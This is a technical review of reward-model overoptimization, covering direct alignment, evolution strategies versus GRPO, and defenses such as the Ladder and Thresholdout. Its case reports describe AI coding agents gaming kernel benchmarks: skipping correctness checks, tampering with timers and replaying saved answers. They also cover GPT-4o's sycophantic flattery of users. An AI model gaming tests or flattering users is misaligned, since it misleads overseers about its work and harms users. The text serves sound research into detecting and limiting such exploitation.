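The point at which optimization turned harmful depended mainly on the reward model, and less on the size of the language model. As the proxy grew, β shrank smoothly, while for reinforcement learning a single value of α fit proxies of every size. A 6-billion-parameter language model started out better than a smaller one and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

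Best-of-n and reinforcement learning had similar gold scores at equal proxy scores, which are a fairer basis for comparison than KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak. The similarity is notable because best-of-n only picks from the original model's answers, while reinforcement learning changes the model thousands of times and samples new answers as it does so. Both methods pushed the gold score past its peak without a reward gradient.

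The gold model, which stands in for a person, shares its architecture with the proxies, and any errors they share will not show up in the gold score. Gao and colleagues give such correlated errors as a reason their results might not transfer to real preferences. However, they saw visually similar curves in a second setting, in which a language model answers questions using a web browser.

### How far more comparisons help

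In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment to test their theorem, which bounds the gain in true approval in terms of the KL budget and the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers paired these answers into up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

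The experiments used two optimization methods, best-of-n and tilting. Best-of-n used n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of KL divergence. Tilting reweights the answers in the pool to approximate the optimum under a KL penalty, without any training.

For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any tested amount of optimization, then examined how this peak grew with the number of comparisons, M. The theorem suggests growth in line with √(log M). With exact labels, a curve of that shape had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99, meaning that it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak score between proxies. A straight line in M had an R² of only 0.57 for the smallest proxy under best-of-n. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the curve's R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96.

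The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), and very slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit also has two free constants, so it tests the shape of the curve, not the height of the theoretical ceiling. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, which suggests how little each extra comparison adds.

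Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the proxy with the least data was trained on two prompts and the one with the most on 1,000. Some of the benefit of a larger M may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

According to the theory, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget risks overoptimization. The fits do not directly test this rule. The researchers used gold scores to locate each peak, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

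The experiments provide little evidence about gradients. Best-of-n and tilting both used the same pool of 8,192 answers, which partly explains why their results agree so closely. Neither could produce an answer outside that pool, whereas an optimizer that changes the model could.

### Overoptimization with no reward model to query

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct alignment, they train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The best-known version, direct preference optimization or DPO, starts from the optimum under a KL penalty of strength λ, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ). Solving for the reward r gives

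r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss removes the constant, because the loss uses only differences between rewards. The resulting loss depends on the language model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. The model acts as its own reward model, and training requires no scores for new answers.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization anyway in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing a quarter of the data and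 got worse after that. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d fit about equally well, which weakens the evidence for the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the comparisons constrain the model too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the original model gives equal probabilities. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no annotator sees C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. A model that gives each of them 50% therefore minimizes the loss, but so does a model that gives each 1% and C 98%. In a small simulation where the training data was a single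 comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

Direct alignment has no separate reward model, so it is not a case of gradient isolation, but it is relevant here because it also involves no reward-model queries. It still leads to overoptimization, so probing a reward model for weaknesses cannot be the only cause. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the mechanisms may differ somewhat: in RLHF the optimizer queries the reward model on unfamiliar answers, whereas in direct alignment unfamiliar answers gain probability without any query. In both, the problem arises with answers that the comparisons do not cover.

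### Do evolution strategies hack less?

Qiu and colleagues reported that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning method they compared them with, GRPO, also uses only scores.

The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward was highest when an answer had the same length as the shortest correct one, and fell with every character of difference. There were two training prompts, one of which asked for 3 + 5 and had the reference answer "8". GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt, and evolution strategies used 30 perturbed copies of the model. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting. When GRPO had a weak KL penalty or none, the model sometimes ended up producing short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties stopped this. Models trained with evolution strategies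 never produced such strings, even without a penalty, and their average reward was at least as high.

This reward is a formula, not an approval model, and it doesn't depend on what an answer means. For the sum, "8" earns the maximum, but "#" would too, so nonsense gains nothing over the right answer. The experiment tests which of several equally rewarded answers an optimizer ends up producing. The more dangerous errors in an approval model make a worse output score higher, like the saturation dial in the photo editor, and this reward had no such error to exploit.

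Qiu and colleagues' most concrete explanation fits this reading. GRPO samples every token at random, so it occasionally produces a stray symbol of the right length and reinforces it. In their version of evolution strategies, only the weights are varied at random, and each perturbed copy always writes its most probable token. A stray symbol therefore appears only if some perturbation makes it the most probable token.

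They also credit the smoothing that comes from averaging over nearby models, but say there is still no direct evidence for this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers slight support with the finding stated in its title. Gradient regularization generally steers training toward flatter regions, where small changes in the weights matter less. If flatness is what helps, developers could pursue it with ordinary reinforcement learning too.

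A third possible explanation is that evolution strategies stay closer to the original model, but later work makes this hard to accept in general. It fits the experiment with short answers, where one evolution strategies setting reached a reward of 0.889 at a KL divergence of 0.27, while GRPO settings with similar rewards had divergences between 0.86 and 1.59. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, one after another. On the first task, evolution strategies had the lower KL divergence, 0.21 nats against 0.38. But training with evolution strategies on mathematics then shifted the model's answers about chemistry by 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 for GRPO, and the weights had moved about 90 to 110 times as far.

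Most of that movement was a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive that, in directions that do not affect the reward, the squared distance grows as a²DT/N, where a is the learning rate, D the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the population size. With a = 0.00075, 4 billion weights and a population of 30, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. Unlike the drift in the 1,000-dimensional example, this drift may have done harm. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose slightly under GRPO.

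*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that KL divergence kept growing during training with evolution strategies while performance on an earlier task declined. Training with GRPO was stable, but it included an explicit KL penalty.

The direction in which training moves the weights may matter more than the distance. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of weight change shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Confining the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the hacking on mathematics problems. We don't know whether this explains the difference between GRPO and evolution strategies, because nobody seems to have measured both methods this way on a task where one of them leads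 to reward hacking.

A more informative test is to run evolution strategies against a learned reward model. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method that adjusts only a few thousand numbers inside a model's LoRA weights. When used to train a 7-billion-parameter model against a reward model for helpfulness and safety, evolution strategies reached a higher reward than GRPO. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, then compared the two models' answers. It preferred each model 12% of the time and called the other 76% ties, so it detected no improvement from the extra reward.

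This is what one would expect if the difference came from evolution strategies exploiting the reward model's errors, but it does not prove that they did. The judge compared the two trained models only with each other, so the result does not show whether either had begun to get worse. In a second experiment, with a different learned reward model, average answer length grew by 19% under evolution strategies and 15% under GRPO. Longer answers are a familiar result of overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Evolution strategies did no better than GRPO on length, even though they stayed closer to the starting model by other measures, including how far the weights moved. I would not read much into a gap of four percentage points, but neither experiment shows any sign that evolution strategies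 resist reward hacking.

In the same work, query counts can vary widely among methods that don't use the reward's gradients. On one instruction-following benchmark, evolution strategies used 1,764,000 queries and GRPO used 122,880. In one comparison on school mathematics, they used almost the same number, 201,600 and 204,800 respectively. These rewards came from fixed rules that take little compute to apply. Korotyshova and colleagues acknowledge that with a reward model that takes more compute, the extra queries could cancel out their method's speed advantage.

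### The missing comparison

None of these studies includes a matched comparison with an optimizer that has reward gradients. They compare score-only methods with each other or, in the case of direct alignment, methods with no separate reward model. They show that overoptimization does not require reward gradients, but not that gradients would make no difference. An optimizer with gradients might reach the same proxy score with a lower gold score or with stranger answers.

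Such an arm is possible. Most reward models for text are neural networks, so they are differentiable, as *∇-Reasoner* (2026) notes. It improves an answer by following the reward gradient. Because tokens are discrete, the reward model receives the most probable token at each position, but the backward pass computes the gradient as if the input had been a smooth blend of all the candidates. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* does something similar for language models that fill in masked text over several steps.

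Both methods steer individual answers and leave the model's weights alone, so they would need adapting before they could be compared with PPO. The blending also introduces an error. The gradient is fairly reliable when the model is nearly certain of a token, because the blend is then close to that token. When the model spreads its probability over many tokens, the blend corresponds to none of them, and the gradient describes how the reward model responds to input that no text could produce. An experiment modeled on that of Gao and colleagues, with the same proxy and language model and an added gradient arm, would have to separate the effect of having the gradient from the effect of approximating it badly.

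## Case reports: evaluators exploited when no gradient existed

Some evaluators have no useful gradient to withhold. A decision-tree model's score changes in jumps, a test program outputs whether code passed and how fast it ran, and a person gives an opinion. An optimizer that exploits one of these does so without reward gradients, and one well-documented case is enough to show that this happens. Case reports can't show how often it happens, because people write up the failures they notice and have little reason to write up searches that went well. They also can't show whether gradients would have made the outcome worse, unless somebody ran the same search with gradients too. Of the four cases below, only the oldest includes such a run. Its evaluator was a neural network whose gradient the main search did not use.

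### Evolved images that fool classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried to evolve pictures that an image classifier would recognize, hoping people would recognize them too. Their main evaluator, AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million photographs and returns a confidence for each of 1,000 classes, such as starfish or baseball. Like an approval model, AlexNet is trained to predict a human judgment, and anyone can check its answer by looking at the picture.

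The search kept the best picture found so far for each class. At every step it copied one of these pictures, changed the copy at random and queried the classifier. The copy replaced the current best picture in any class where the classifier gave it a higher confidence. One query therefore tested a picture against all 1,000 classes, and the search kept even tiny gains in confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the pictures in two ways. The direct version was a list of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel, which mutations changed independently. The indirect version was a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its color, so one mutation could change the whole picture in a coordinated way. Such networks tend to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people choose which pictures to breed, had already used these networks to make recognizable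 objects, so the search could in principle have done the same.

The evolutionary search produced static and abstract patterns. With the direct version, AlexNet's median confidence across classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had pictures with at least 99%. With the indirect version, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly (86.7%). The picture classified as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and the one classified as a remote control was a grid of buttons. On LeNet, a smaller network that reads handwritten digits, both versions reached a median of 99.99% within 200 generations. Nguyen and colleagues report the number of generations but not the number of queries.

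Gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average training picture plus faint noise, quickly reached 99.99% confidence for the 20 classes shown, and the pictures were again mostly unrecognizable. The gradient therefore made a large difference for an optimizer that adjusts raw pixels. The dimension factor from optimization theory may explain much of that difference, since direct evolution succeeded in under 50 generations on the digits, which have only 784 pixels. But indirect evolution closed most of the gap without a gradient by making changes that affect many pixels together. Finite-difference training of image generators similarly benefited from changes that made sense in a picture.

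Gradient ascent did not clearly produce worse pictures than evolution at the same confidence. All three methods produced unrecognizable images, each with its own look. When the researchers shrank the pixel values slightly at each step of gradient ascent, the images became more recognizable and the average confidence was still 98.6%. With this mild constraint, gradient ascent came closer to what people would accept than unconstrained evolution did. The comparison is loose because Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, showed far fewer classes for gradient ascent, and did not match the amount of computation.

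Their explanation for the fooling images applies to every method. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on the "starfish" side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. The classifier gives high confidence to a picture deep inside that region even if the picture resembles nothing in the training data.

Many of the errors carried over to a second network. Another copy of AlexNet, trained from a different random start, gave the same label to about 64% of the pictures evolved against the first, though both copies were at least 99% confident in only 6% of the pictures. The search also worked against the average confidence of three different networks, finding pictures that scored at least 90% for 231 classes within 4,000 generations.

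Retraining had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to the digit network and retrained it, repeating this until they had 15 networks. Evolution still reached a median of 99.15% against the last one. With AlexNet, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained AlexNet had partly learned to spot the style of the indirect version, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures in the new class. It might therefore do worse against a search that represents pictures differently.

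### A dispute over designed molecules

Anyone can see at a glance that static is not a starfish, but checking whether a designed molecule works as a drug is much harder. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, therefore used other models as the check. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment but interpreted the results differently.

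The evaluator was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classified a molecule as active or inactive against a particular protein. The score was the share of trees that classified it as active. The trees took 1,024 yes-or-no features of the molecule as input, so neither the input nor the score could change smoothly. Three programs used this score to guide their search. One mutated and recombined molecules, one retrained a language model on the best molecules it had generated, and one moved a swarm of search points through a compressed representation of molecules.

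For each of three proteins, Renz and colleagues split the known molecules in half and trained a random forest on the first half to guide the search. They also trained two control forests that had no influence on the search, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the second half. If a molecule scored well for sound reasons, the controls should have rated it highly too. But the search score kept rising while the control scores leveled off much lower, and in some runs fell. Langevin and colleagues saw the same gap when they ran each search for 151 rounds. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one forest or of its training data, and advised stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

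Their conclusion assumes that the forests agree about ordinary molecules. To test this, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of the molecules before training and added chemically similar variants to get steadier estimates. The forests disagreed. For the protein EGFR, the set-aside molecules with the highest search scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the forest trained on the other half, even though no search had optimized them. Across the three proteins, the average gap among the top scorers was about 0.3.

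This resembles the winner's curse that appeared with normal errors, since a second model with different errors does not repeat the first one's overestimates. Langevin and colleagues estimated how much of the gap this could explain. For each optimized molecule, they drew control scores from ordinary molecules with a similar search score, then calculated the range that should contain 95% of the results. The control scores from the searches never fell below this range. They mainly blame small and noisy data. For EGFR, only 40 of 842 molecules were active, leaving about 20 for each half.

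They then built two tasks on which the forests did agree. In one, they put similar molecules in both halves. In the other, they changed the forests' settings to make them less sensitive to individual molecules. This time the control scores rose along with the search score. But they also started the searches from the set-aside molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had used a random sample from a large database. Starting closer to the training data may have kept the searches among molecules that the forests could score reliably, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from better forests.

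The estimated range is also weak at high scores. No set-aside EGFR molecule scored much above 0.6, so there were no ordinary molecules to compare with any optimized molecule that did. Langevin and colleagues concede that the searches may still exploit biases.

Some of their own results suggest this. On both tasks where the forests agreed, the language model produced molecules that no chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. The control scores did not reveal the problem. A control model can reveal only errors it does not share, and the control forests presumably had the same gaps as the forest that guided the search.

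*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a similar failure with a different kind of evaluator, a docking program that estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. The paper calls docking scores "highly exploitable" because greasy molecules that bind to many proteins and dissolve poorly still score well. A search that optimized only the docking score produced large molecules of this kind.

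The dispute about the forests matters little for gradient isolation. Search programs exploited an evaluator without its gradient if Renz and colleagues are right, and if Langevin and colleagues are right, selecting on a poor score was enough to produce molecules that the score overrated.

### A search that got past its own tests

An evaluator can also be an ordinary computer program. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the company Sakana AI built to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Language models proposed kernels for 250 operations from the KernelBench benchmark. A test program compiled each kernel, compared its output with that of a reference program, and timed it.

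The system tried 40 kernels per operation, in ten rounds of four. In each round, the language models received up to five earlier kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, along with summaries of error messages and measurements of where a kernel spent its time. This feedback is much more informative than a score alone, but it includes no derivative.

Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" matched or beat the standard version on 186 operations, with a median speedup of 1.52 times and reported speedups of over 50 times on a few operations. A Twitter user, @main_horse, then tested some of the kernels and helped the company discover that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues say this happened in "a small percentage of cases", while a company statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA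 Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) says "a number of cases". The company had checked its top kernels for accuracy and for trivial code but missed the problem. It has since closed the loophole.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how easily a kernel can pass KernelBench's tests without doing the required calculation. KernelBench runs the reference program first, so a kernel could pick up the correct answer from it. Some operations are also insensitive to the random test inputs. One subtracts 2 from every input and replaces negative results with zero. If all the inputs are between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero, so a kernel that only returns zeros will pass. No series of small improvements leads to such a kernel, since code either does the calculation or skips it. But a language model can propose the shortcut outright,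 much as DDPO's image generator stumbled on writing captions into its pictures.

In September 2025 the company published a closer look at the benchmark, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer version of the system got an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the operations. Leaving out operations with weak tests or inefficient reference programs reduced the average to 1.49 times.

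Two of the excluded operations had produced some of the most impressive results in February. One includes a step that applies softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the share of a single number is always 1 and a kernel can fill in a constant. A kernel that did so was 124 times faster than the reference. Its output was correct, but the speedup doesn't measure skill at writing kernels. The other operation multiplies by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row. The reference program did the full multiplication, and a kernel that only scaled the rows was 51 times faster, which was a real improvement on a poor reference. Most of the excluded operations had inefficient references, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is not a measure of cheating.

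*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, gives a better idea of how common cheating is. It rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating at a lower precision than the task required. In 134 cases the agent tampered with the functions that measure time, and in 100 it moved work to where the timer did not record it. Another 67 kernels saved their answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed run. These figures cover only the exploits that the benchmark's checks caught, and other agents or tests could give very different rates. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* depends less on recognizing particular tricks. It follows thousands of attempts by agents to optimize code and evaluates the results on tasks held back from the agents.

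A second measurement can also alert developers to an exploit they were not looking for. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the staff suspected reward hacking and found the exploit. A smaller gain might not have attracted attention.

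### Users as the evaluator

Training on human approval is the extreme case of withholding gradients, because a person's opinion has no gradient that anyone could release. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly on users' votes. It withdrew the update in April 2025, days after release, because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

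OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI does not say how many votes there were, or whether it used them directly or first trained a model to predict them. Either way, the users supplied only a verdict on each answer, which is all that reinforcement learning needs.

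The number of verdicts need not have been a constraint. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier the same week, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them voted once a week, there would be 500,000 verdicts a week. Far fewer can be enough to steer a model. One researcher improved an image generator using choices within 3,200 pairs of pictures.

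OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This is the company's early assessment, not an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI saw some cases where memory made the sycophancy worse. User feedback therefore likely contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

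The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

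The A/B test was a poor check on the votes because it relied on much the same evidence. It measured thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. An answer that wins a vote by flattering the user is likely to do well on these measures too. By basing the release decision on the test, OpenAI selected for short-term approval a second time.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Users had helped reveal a fault that their own votes had probably encouraged. This could happen because users vote on one answer at a time, but may notice that the model agrees with almost everything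 only after a few days of use.

In the other cases, the evaluator was a program or a model, and people could overrule it once they saw what it had accepted. Here, at least part of the error was in the human votes. A model that predicted every vote perfectly would have rewarded the same flattery, even if its gradients were kept secret. Withholding the gradients could at most have protected against any further errors the model made in predicting the votes.

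## Studies of what does limit exploitation through scores

Competitors in machine-learning competitions have access much like what remains when an approval model's gradients are withheld. Organizers keep the labels of a test set secret, competitors submit predictions, and each submission earns a score on a public leaderboard. Competitors never see a gradient, but they can still overfit to the test set by submitting often, because every score contains a little information about the secret labels. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem, called "adaptive" because each submission can depend on earlier scores. Research in this field has produced restrictions on this kind of access, with proofs of how much they help.

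### An attack on a leaderboard

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose the secret labels are n zeros and ones. The attacker submits k random lists of zeros and ones, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. A list that scores above 50% does so by luck, but it still matches more of the secret labels than it misses, and the vote combines these small advantages. Blum and Hardt proved that the final list's lead over guessing grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

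With 4,000 labels, an average kept list is right about 50.6% of the time. After 1,000 submissions, a vote among the kept lists would be right on about 61% of the labels behind the leaderboard, but on only half of any other labels. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard and 8,000 not used for scoring. The final list's leaderboard score was far higher than its true accuracy, which was no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores does little to prevent this. With 4,000 labels, the proof holds with errors of up to 0.016 in each score, and the competition platform Kaggle rounded to 0.00001.

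The attack is close to the score-function estimator. In both, the optimizer tries random variations and moves toward the ones that scored well.

### The Ladder

In Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder, the organizer records the lowest error rate so far and fixes a margin, say one percentage point. The organizer then computes each submission's error rate on the secret labels. If it is lower than the record by more than the margin, the organizer rounds it to the nearest point, announces it, and makes it the new record. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old record. With a record of 30%, a submission with an error rate of 28.4% gets the answer 28%, while submissions at 29.5% and 45% both get the answer 30%. The attacker can therefore no longer tell which of two poor lists happened to have the lower error rate.

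The proof counts the possible histories of the record. If the record must fall by at least a percentage point each time, it can fall only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions arrive. The competitor learns only when it fell and to what value, so relatively few histories are possible, and the test scores are unlikely to be far off in any of them. With a suitable margin, the record's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n labels. For 4,000 labels, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by only 13%, while √(k/n) grows 32-fold.

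A second version of the Ladder sets its own margin, using a statistical test of whether the new submission is really better. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to this version, and the record still strayed no further than expected from the best of k random lists. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the differences near the top were not statistically significant, so the restriction seems to do honest competitors little harm.

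The Ladder would protect an approval model less. An evolutionary search like the one that fooled AlexNet requires only feedback on whether a new candidate beat the best score so far. The Ladder's margin would hide very small gains, which should slow the exploitation of errors that raise the score only slightly with each change. But turning up the saturation in the photo editor produces large gains, and the Ladder would report every one. A competition's secret labels are normally correct, so its scores mislead mainly because the test set is a finite sample, whereas the photo editor's approval model is wrong about saturation no matter how many photos it scores.

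### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst who can examine a training set freely but can access a holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. In each query, the analyst requests an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout computes it on both sets. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst cannot locate it exactly.

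With Thresholdout, an analyst learns little about the holdout except after overfitting the training set. Dwork and colleagues proved that Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, the size of the holdout, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than n².

In the main experiment, the training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. On an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found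 a good classifier through Thresholdout.

Their other algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a result fails to replicate there. It caps both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers.

A developer could copy Thresholdout's design with two approval models. The optimizer would have the first model, including its weights and gradients, but would receive the second model's answers only when the two disagreed. Thresholdout's proofs don't apply directly, because they concern averages over independent examples, not two networks' scores for a single picture.

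### How much ten answers can reveal

Both defenses work by limiting how much the optimizer learns. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turned this idea into a general bound. Suppose each candidate i has a measured score φᵢ, equal to its true value μᵢ plus a random error, and someone picks candidate T after learning something about the scores. The selection bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T, the amount by which the chosen candidate's score overstates its value. Russo and Zou proved that

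|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I),

where σ measures the spread of the errors and I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, in nats. I is zero if the choice ignores the scores. With m candidates it is at most log m. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root in their own ceiling, σ√(2K), to this kind of analysis.

Suppose a selector can ask ten yes-or-no questions about the scores, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the answers carry at most log 1,024 = 6.93 nats. The final choice depends on the scores only through the answers, and processing the answers cannot add information, so I is also at most 6.93. The bias is then at most σ√13.86, or about 3.7σ. Selection can come close to this limit, because ten well-chosen questions are enough to identify the largest of 1,024 normal errors, which averages about 3.2σ.

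The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The errors must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The rare, enormous bonuses in the earlier example violate this.
- The list of candidates must be fixed in advance, though it can be as long as the list of all possible pictures.
- The selector must have no other information about the errors, such as a copy of the weights or access to a similar model.
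- The bound covers only the average over repeated draws of the errors. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out that this does not guarantee a small bias with high probability in any one case.

For an approval model, the "true value" in this bound may not be true approval. If the randomness comes from the sample of comparisons, μᵢ is the average score output i would get from many approval models, each trained on a fresh sample. If all of these models overrate saturated photos, that error is part of μᵢ, and the bound does not count it.

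The bound also weakens quickly. At one bit each, the 3,200 human choices that improved an image generator allow a bias of up to 67σ, which rules out nothing of practical interest. Even a single score reported to 32 bits allows 6.7σ. To limit exploitation through information alone, an owner could give out only dozens of coarse answers.

### Why Kaggle competitors overfit so little

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) found little overfitting to the leaderboards of 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, despite how easy the majority-vote attack is. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. The difference between a submission's two scores indicates how far it has overfitted the leaderboard.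 Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, although some competitions drew up to 35,000 submissions. Most of the large gaps came from competitions with non-random splits or very small test sets, including one with only 90 public examples.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, cites this result as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem with reusing benchmarks. But that does not mean an approval model can safely answer thousands of queries from an optimizer.

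Kaggle limits how often a team can submit. In the photo-quality competition, 200 teams made about nine submissions each. With 50 submissions and 10,000 labels, even the majority-vote attack would raise a guesser's score to only about 51.6%. By comparison, finite-difference training of an image generator used roughly 173,000 queries.

Competitors also submit real attempts at the task, usually models fitted to the training data. Russo and Zou show that when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, the choice depends less on noise and the bias shrinks. According to Blum and Hardt, analysts who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is well above their previous best in effect follow the Ladder. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) suggests that a drop on the leaderboard also warns competitors that they have overfitted their own validation data. Competitors have little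 reason to exploit the public set, since the private set decides who wins. By contrast, an optimizer trained on an approval model's score is trained only to raise that score.

Automation alone does not explain the difference. Hyperparameter optimization programs try many settings of a learning algorithm and keep the one that does best on validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for overtuning, a form of overfitting to the validation data, and found none in about 60% of the runs it examined. These programs choose among reasonable settings, whereas the majority-vote attack can submit any list of labels.

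The exceptions on Kaggle are more relevant to approval models. In several competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, the two sets of examples came from different distributions, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such shifts may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse. An approval model trained on ordinary outputs faces a similar shift when an optimizer starts producing unusual ones.

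### KL budgets and early stopping

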